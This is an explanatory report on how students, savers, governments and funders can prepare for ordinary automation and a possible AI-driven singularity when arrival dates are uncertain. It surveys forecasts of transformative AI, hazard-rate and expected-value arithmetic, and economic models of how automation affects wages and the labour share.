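# Preparing for near-term automation and for a possible singularity when the dates are unknown

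## The two futures and the decision they pose

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do for pay, within an economy that otherwise works as it did before. A singularity is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and pushes technological and economic change far beyond historical rates. People have lived with automation for more than two centuries and know roughly how to prepare for it, by learning skills that employers want and keeping some savings. A singularity would be unprecedented and would upset most such plans. Nobody knows whether one will come in a few years, in several decades or never. Students, savers, governments and charitable funders have to divide limited time and money between preparing for each future without knowing the date of either.

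### Automation and the singularity

Economists usually define automation by tasks rather than whole jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe it as technology that lets capital, meaning machines and software, replace labour in a range of tasks. Making a shirt takes spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and a machine can take over one of these while people do the rest. Machines took over spinning and weaving early in the Industrial Revolution, which set off the Luddite riots. Horse-powered reapers, and later tractors, then took over much farm work. As people lost these tasks, new ones appeared for them, and labour remained central to production.

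The idea of a singularity starts from the possibility that machines could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

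The term "singularity" became popular later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, though he apparently meant ordinary technological progress. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that window has four years left.

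In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. People would still think at their normal speed, and parliaments, courts and universities would keep their normal schedules.

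Automation may lead to a singularity or continue without one. Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, and counted this among its symptoms. He also described a future in which hardware stops improving and the singularity never comes, though computers remain very powerful. For some years, workers losing tasks to software might not be able to tell which of these futures they were in.

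### Transformative AI

"Singularity" is too vague a term to put a date on, so most forecasters use some version of *transformative AI*. That term owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. It also gives a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of several ways. The system could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, for example as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

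"Transformative AI" is a deliberately broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. An AI that was brilliant at a few sciences and poor at everything else could be transformative without being either.

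The definition is still vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four versions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, because nobody has spelled out what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would require. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks planners can live with this. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), he compares them to hikers whose route goes up through a cloud. The hikers will never agree on which step took them inside it, but they were right to pack ropes for the poor visibility. His own threshold is the point at which AI brings changes on the scale of civilisation, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress. He picks that point because plans that come to fruition after it will probably be badly disrupted.

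The *arrival date* is the year in which transformative AI, as a given forecaster defines it, first exists. That year can change a good deal with the definition. Karnofsky's employment test concerns what AI could do at a competitive price, while Ord's example concerns what has already happened to people's jobs. The effect on jobs could come years after the capability, and workers have more reason to care about the effect.

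### One 20-year-old, four choices

A 20-year-old with 40,000 dollars in savings could spend the money and four years on a degree, learn a manual trade, or start work now and put the savings into shares. She could also go into work meant to make a singularity go well, such as research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

This example uses invented round numbers to show how much depends on the date. Suppose the degree uses up her savings, costs her 25,000 dollars a year in lost wages, and then adds 20,000 a year to her pay. Training for the trade takes two years, costs a total of 30,000 dollars in fees and lower pay, and then adds 10,000 a year. Shares return 3% a year above inflation, in line with the "few percent" that Ord assumed in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014. The extra pay ends when transformative AI arrives or when she turns 65. The table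 shows her gain or loss in dollars compared with taking an ordinary job now and leaving the savings idle, without discounting later income.

| Choice | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 15 years | Not in her lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | −105,000 | +80,000 | +680,000 |
| Manual trade | −20,000 | +100,000 | +400,000 |
| Shares | +4,000 | +22,000 | +111,000 |
| Work on the singularity | Useful only if she can help almost at once | Time to train, contribute and recruit others | Her main aim comes to little; pay and general skills remain |

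On these figures, the degree pays for itself only if arrival is more than 11 years away, and it beats the trade only if arrival is more than 17 years away. Other assumptions would change these thresholds but not remove them, and she has to choose without knowing whether arrival will come before or after them.

The table's results depend most on the assumption that her extra pay stops at arrival while her shares carry on as normal. Both parts of that assumption could be badly wrong. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero under AGI. Owning shares could then matter far more than the table suggests. A singularity that went badly could make every row worthless. The right-hand column is uncertain too, because 45 years of ordinary automation could wipe out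 the premium on the degree or the trade.

Students already reason this way. In *College Life with Short AGI Timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate points out that a hard course makes sense at the start of a 40-year career because the knowledge is useful for so many years. In a career of less than ten years, the same course takes up whole percentage points of the remaining productive time. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, each year at college is "one year subtracted from your short career", as quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. The argument is sound if the date is right, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust the date.

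### Likelihood, leverage and lead time

People debating such choices often conflate how likely a future is, how much difference preparation would make if it came, and how long the preparation takes.

The first two multiply. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, writes the value of a little extra work on a problem as

$$v = p \times m$$

where $p$ is the probability of facing the problem and $m$ is the probability that the extra work solves it. His subject was research on AI safety, and he took it as common ground that AI was much more likely to come later than within the next 20 years. He still argued that the early case might be getting too little attention. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so one more person makes a bigger difference. The amount of good that a unit of preparation does, given arrival in a particular range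 of dates, is its *leverage*. An unlikely date with high leverage can deserve more effort than a likely date with low leverage.

*Lead time is* how long a preparation takes before it begins to help. Ord gives the example of his own books, which each need about five years to have an effect, counting the writing, the publisher's schedule and the time for readers to find it. He once thought this ruled out writing another, because he treated the possibility that transformative AI would arrive first as if it were probable. But he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at only about 1 in 5, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have had otherwise.

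With lead time included, the value of a preparation before subtracting its cost is

$$V = \sum_{t > L} p(t)\,m(t)$$

where $L$ is the lead time, $p(t)$ is the probability of arrival in year $t$ and $m(t)$ is the good that the preparation does if arrival falls in that year. Ord's shortcut treats $m(t)$ as the same for every date after the book takes effect. For the degree it keeps rising, because each further year before arrival is another year of higher pay. That is why a small probability of a very late arrival can carry much of a degree's expected value.

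Some lead times are hard to shorten. Ord's 2014 essay compares certain kinds of research to a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. Starting early also helps with education and investment, since skills stay in use for longer and returns compound. But the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what would help, which Ord calls nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it could so easily address the wrong thing. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for general resources such as money, influence and broad skills, because their owner can decide later how to use them.

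This arithmetic needs probabilities, and those are in dispute. Forecasters' central estimates run from around 2030 to the 2040s, and many of the same people give real weight to dates well outside that range. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* supplies the standard term, deep uncertainty, for cases where experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of how the system works, or how to value the possible outcomes. The 20-year-old faces all three problems. Experts give her different dates and different accounts of what AI will do to wages, and she may not know how to weigh her own income against a slight chance of helping everyone. RAND warns that the usual method of predicting the future and then acting on the prediction leads to overconfidence in such cases.

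Waiting for better evidence does little to solve the problem. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will still be possible. If the student waits a year, every preparation that needs lead time also starts a year later.

### Who is deciding

Workers and students mainly decide how to use their years, and they can hold only one or two careers at a time. Savers decide what to do with money, which they can spread over many assets and move again next month. In both roles a household is trying to protect its own income, and it can do little to change the arrival date or the outcome. It also has to get through the bad cases, because a plan that does well on average doesn't help a family that runs out of money in the second year.

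Few households would stake their savings on a one-in-ten chance, but a foundation with many grants can do well even if most of them fail. As a funder, Karnofsky asked what the highest imaginable impact of any cause was, even if the scenario was unlikely. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and regarded that as an important reason to make the risks a top priority. Research organisations also aim to change the outcome, but their work has longer lead times than a grant. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which was new to Ord. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

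Governments are responsible for their citizens' incomes during ordinary automation, and they also have some power over how a singularity would go. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to use that power early, for instance by ensuring that data centres and the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries. Some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, may be feasible only before anyone knows who would end up with the most power.

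A group can also hedge in a way that one person cannot, because some members can prepare for arrival in three years while others start projects that need ten. Ord thinks uncertainty about dates matters even more for this joint portfolio than for any individual's plans. If the 20-year-old takes up the fourth choice, she joins such a group, and what it most needs from her may differ from what would best protect her own income.

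## What forecasters say about dates, and how to plan with a wide range

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should have *broad timelines* for transformative AI, a spread of probability that includes next year, the 2040s and the end of the century. People who argue about the date tend to expect it either within a few years or in decades, and Ord thinks most people should join neither camp. A person's *timeline distribution* is the set of probabilities they give to each possible arrival date. Ord's has a median of 2038, so he thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years.

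### Why Ord wants a wide range

Ord starts from the disagreement among well-informed people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Ord says that when two equals disagree, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

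Ord adds that the experts are themselves unsure. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, who was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Like most published forecasts, his distribution has a steep early peak and a long tail to the right. Ord also compares three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart but the curves overlapped a good deal, and he thinks it would be reasonable to average the three.

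Both camps now expect AGI sooner than they once did. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. "Long timelines" once meant no AGI for at least 30 years, and many who held that view now say 10 or 20.

### The latest forecasts

Ord kept his median in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July. He thinks writing code may not be what limits AI research, which also requires choosing experiments and inventing new designs. He had not yet seen AI do that well. He said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought it less likely than a later date.

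Other forecasters revised their forecasts sharply in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

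They had all read the same report, but their separate methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher that were more than a year apart. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave about July to September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, which lets automation speed up further automation, gave a median of February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched the factor of 1.7.

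Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecasts a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round of questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050.

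| Forecaster and date | What they are dating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
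| Ord, speaking to Wiblin, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | Median 2050 |
| Erdil, in Ord's essay for Forethought, March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Some of the gap comes from the different thresholds. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company while most offices carry on as before. Ord guesses that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to match senior staff, depending on the job, because some of what those staff know comes only from living through events. A safety researcher may care most about the last date at which people can still change course.

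The thresholds don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. LEAP's threshold is in most respects lower than the one in the second row of the table, yet its median is more than 20 years later. Part of that gap may be because LEAP's forecasts are out of date, since the panel answered about six months before METR's estimate came out, but the rest looks like real disagreement.

A forecast with no threshold is close to useless for planning. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its list of predictions with just "AGI 2027". Lee points out that nobody will be able to grade this prediction a year later, because Benaich doesn't define AGI.

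### Whether some experts have better evidence

Ord's argument from disagreement treats the experts as equals. If some of them have better evidence or better judgement, everyone else should lean towards their dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

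Some forecasts were far too conservative. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most of his fellow LEAP panelists, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

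This is a good reason to give the panel's 2050 forecast less weight than the panel's size and credentials suggest, but a weaker reason to trust any particular early date. Most of Todd's questions depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so a forecaster who got that right would have scored well on nearly all of them. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting when the wider world will change.

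The forecasters with the best information were surprised too. In August, less than three months before their update, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Forecasters who share evidence can still disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland run the same model, each with his own estimates for its inputs. A reader commented on the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that their predictions of when AI would beat top experts had not converged, and one of the forecasters replied that this was causing them "angst".

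Small differences in the inputs are enough to produce such gaps. The AI Futures Project also published a simple method in August for dating an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The method extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo put this at 2, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The wait is then

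$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which points to about May 2028. The group's own reading of staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months. Put that into the same formula and the wait drops to 15 months, or about November 2027. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, found the full model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%.

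A reader has good reason to give some forecasters more weight than others, but doing so shifts the range earlier and still leaves it wide. Suppose she gives three quarters of the weight to the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, a 50% chance before 2028, and one quarter to Ord, whose distribution implies roughly 6% by the same date. The combined figure is about 39% before 2028 and 61% later, though the two forecasts use slightly different thresholds. Ord's conclusion is better supported than his premise that the experts are equals. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable, but it places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion.

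### Working with a distribution

Planners can use a distribution more easily if they divide it into periods that matter to them. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March distribution by US presidential term and reports a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but on these figures a government that planned only for it would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

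The percentages also show how to update if nothing happens. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 without transformative AI. Its 28% is gone, and the remaining 72% has to be scaled back up to 100%:

$$P(\text{period } i \mid \text{no arrival before } T) = \frac{p_i}{1 - F(T)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability for a period and $F(T)$ is the total probability before date $T$. For the next term, the result is 35 divided by 72, or about 49%.

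| Period | Chance in March 2026 | Chance if nothing has happened by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | – |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

In March 2026 the median was about four years off. After almost three years with no arrival, it would be just past January 2033, again about four years off. The forecaster would have correctly applied the same distribution throughout, but someone who watched only the median would think he kept pushing the date back to avoid being wrong.

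The calculation assumes that people learn nothing in the meantime except that arrival hasn't happened, but they would also know how fast AI had been improving. If it hadn't happened by January 2029, two years of stalled progress would justify much later dates than the table gives, while AI running most of its own research would justify earlier ones. Kokotajlo's March percentages are also out of date. The November forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gives a 35–65% chance of reaching the same threshold before 2028, a year before the current term ends.

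Many plans need a yearly figure instead. The *hazard rate* is the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before that year. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5. If the hazard rate $h$ is the same in each of those years, then

$$(1-h)^5 = 0.8 \quad\text{so}\quad h = 1 - 0.8^{1/5} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4% a year. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low, because each later year's chance applies only to the futures in which AI has not yet arrived. Subtracting 4.4% for each year of waiting also gives a quick discount. Something that pays off in three years, and only if transformative AI has not come first, keeps about 87% of its value.

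Using 4.4% indefinitely would be a mistake. A constant rate would put the median in about 2041, but Ord's is 2038, so his hazard rate has to rise to an average of about 6.5% a year between 2031 and 2038. It then has to fall to an average of about 1.8% a year for the rest of the period, because his interval extends to 100 years. Kokotajlo's March figures also rise and then fall, but at a higher level, with about 11% a year for the rest of the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after.

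The fall makes sense even though AI will presumably be better in 2050 than now, because a long wait would suggest that the problem is hard. Ord told Wiblin that if simply scaling up AI has not produced extremely powerful systems by the early or mid-2030s, reaching AGI may take further conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can say when those will come.

### Common errors in reading the dates

Planning around the median alone is probably the most common mistake. The 20-year-old's degree pays for itself only if arrival is more than 11 years away. She would clearly skip it if she considered only Kokotajlo's March median of 2030, but the same forecast puts 24% on dates after January 2037, which is close to her break-even point. In some of those futures the degree is worth several hundred thousand dollars to her. To decide whether that justifies the cost, she would need to calculate the degree's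 expected value over the full range of dates.

Medians also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 as of April 2025, the end of 2029 as of August, and December 2030 as of January 2026. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months. A student who revised her plans to match his latest median would have lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them in 2026.

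The most likely single year is an even worse guide than the median when the distribution has a long tail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and many news outlets reported the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord worries that if a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it, even those who had always said a later date was more likely.

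Readers can also easily mistake forecasts of what could happen for forecasts of what will. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If such a forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out would lower the estimate to 35%. Mowshowitz also expects timelines to lengthen if the AI companies or governments act together to slow development.

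Wide uncertainty also tempts people to pick whichever credible date suits them. A minister who would rather not deal with AI can cite an expert who says 2045, and a student who would rather not study can cite one who says 2027. Ord compares the minister to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but the mayor can't act as though that were certain. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback. One person may not be able to avoid both faults in every project, but can at least notice which one a plan has.

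On Ord's figures, someone who waits five years for the uncertainty to clear runs a 1 in 5 risk that transformative AI comes first. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should, on average, narrow the forecast for an automated coder, but could easily widen it. If progress looks slow, the probability spreads over more years. When strong evidence did come, in November 2026, it pointed to events only months away.

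## What automation and a singularity would do to jobs, wages and wealth

Most forecasts of arrival dates are about what AI will be able to do. Whether people then keep their jobs, and at what pay, depends on how widely firms use AI, how much work only people can still do, and how fast the economy builds new machines. Economists usually model each job as a bundle of tasks.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

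A nurse checks on patients, draws blood, decides whom to treat first, charts vital signs and orders supplies. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online guide to the company's economic scenarios, describes how AI might affect each part of her job. Software could take over the charting and ordering and help her write discharge instructions faster, but it can't bathe a patient. She may also gain tasks that nobody did before, such as checking how well an AI ranks incoming patients.

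When software takes over the charting, the money the hospital used to pay for those hours goes to the software's owners. Economists call this the displacement effect, or substitution. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers the *labour share*, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can also lower demand for workers even while it raises productivity.

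The *productivity effect* works in the opposite direction. If cheaper charting makes care cheaper, hospitals may treat more patients and so need more of the work nurses still do. How much more depends on how much the software saves. Software that is barely cheaper than a nurse replaces as many paid hours as software that costs almost nothing, but it leaves far less money to spend on other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". As long as people keep enough tasks of their own, these technologies can hurt them more than automation that saves much more money.

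New tasks raise the labour share and the demand for labour. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's results as showing that new tasks appeared in the US about as fast as machines took over old ones from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves attribute the slower employment growth of the later period to this shortage of new tasks, faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and slower productivity growth.

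### When wages keep rising and when they collapse

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages as machines become able to do nearly all work. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least. New jobs don't add tasks to the ranking, because they only recombine tasks that people could already do. "Prompt engineering", for example, combines choosing a goal, writing, reading and judging the result. So a new job helps workers only if it includes some tasks that machines still can't do.

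The tasks are complements, which means that having more of one is a poor replacement for lacking another. While machines do most of them, the few that need people hold up production, and workers can command high wages. Labour keeps this scarcity value as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $\Phi$ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $L$ is the number of workers, and $K$ is the amount of capital, counted in units that can each do as much as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold comes when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond it, there isn't enough human-only work to occupy everyone. Some people end up doing tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. Since all workers compete for the same jobs, everyone's wage falls to that level.

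Wages start falling before the threshold. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are strong complements, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85%, which a worker who had seen only the rise would have had no reason to expect.

More capital raises the threshold. With 20 units per worker it is about 95%. Automation also raises the return on capital, which encourages people to build more of it, so Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose the difficulty of tasks has no upper limit, and each year machines take over a constant share $a$ of the tasks that people still have to themselves. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula for the long-run growth rate of wages, $g_w$, becomes

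$$g_w = \begin{cases} 2a & \text{if } a \le 0.09 \\ 2(0.18 - a) & \text{if } 0.09 < a \le 0.18 \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 0.18 \end{cases}$$

When $a$ is 1% a year, wages grow by 2%, close to what rich countries are used to. Up to 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but the supply of capital limits their growth, and faster automation slows it. Above 18%, the rate at which capital can grow in the long run, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there. The exact percentages depend on simplified assumptions, and nobody should expect wages to grow by 18% a year. The useful result is that the same technology can raise or lower wages, depending on how fast automation proceeds.

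If the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit, wages eventually collapse however much people save. Once machines can do every task, a worker can earn no more than it costs to use a machine instead. Korinek and Suh's argument for a limit is that the brain has finite computing capacity. The argument against a limit is mostly that for two centuries people have moved on to more complex work as machines took over the simpler kind. But that history would look the same with or without a limit until machines came close to it, so it can't settle the question.

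Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Case | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, and output grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
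| A bout of automation | A large share within a few years, then a long tail of harder tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage "collapse" in these simulations is a fall of almost two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Meanwhile the economy starts growing at 18% a year, and workers who own no capital get none of that growth.

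Some of Korinek and Suh's extensions make the outlook for workers worse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital can't keep accumulating at the same pace. When the fixed resource takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25 years. Other extensions are more favourable to workers. For example, if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep rising even when machines could do everything.

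Automating research could also help wages, because it makes everything more productive, including labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough of it sets off a singularity in which output grows without limit in finite time. Labour's share of income would fall sharply while total income grew enormously, and *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey of such models, concludes that wages could rise or fall. The outcome depends partly on how scarce natural resources are and on which kinds of technology improve. For the 20-year-old choosing whether to take a degree, a singularity could therefore raise or lower her pay after it arrives.

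### Planning for several scenarios

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek (2023) therefore advised governments not to base their economic plans on a single scenario. He gave each of three scenarios a chance of more than 10%: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five. He wanted policymakers to test how existing institutions would cope in each, fix the weak points, and have expert teams regularly revise the probabilities. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview by Sablik (2025), he recommended that governments draw up a plan for the radical scenarios now and activate it if events move toward one of them.

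The approach has spread to the International Monetary Fund, which held a scenario exercise with Korinek's research initiative in December 2025. Its *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* calls for treating AI as a "macro-critical transition" rather than an ordinary technology shock. The shortest of Korinek's 2023 scenarios would end in 2028, and some forecasters still consider that timeline realistic.

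Scenario planning works better for a finance ministry, which can write three plans and use one, than for a worker, who has only one set of skills. Korinek told Sablik that under early AGI, the knowledge people have spent years acquiring could become a "legacy asset". He compared today's students to apprentice spinners and weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

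In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated a much smaller effect. He multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, taking both numbers from existing studies of AI at work. By Hulten's theorem, the product is approximately the productivity gain for the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues describe their mildest scenario, in which AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030, as only slightly above his estimate.

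Their more dramatic scenarios start from nearly the same arithmetic. They write the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s_L$ is the labour share, $m$ is the fraction of human work that AI can affect, $d$ is how much of that work people actually do with AI, and $a$ is the gain each time they do, measured in logarithms. With $s_L$ at 0.6, the mildest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.7%. The most extreme gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Each of the other three terms differs by at most a factor of three between these scenarios, but because they are multiplied together, the results differ by a factor of 20.

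Acemoglu's figure is therefore best read as an estimate for AI about as capable and as widely used as the AI in the studies he drew on. It is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do far more. It also includes only savings on tasks, so it would leave out most of the effect if AI greatly sped up science.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. The study divides US workers into those in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and account for about 62% of employment, and those in all other occupations, such as construction. In the scenarios, AI directly affects cognitive occupations and leaves the tasks in the others unchanged. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, because they want to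 show what different beliefs about AI would imply.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Part of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, against the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
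| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, against the path without AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
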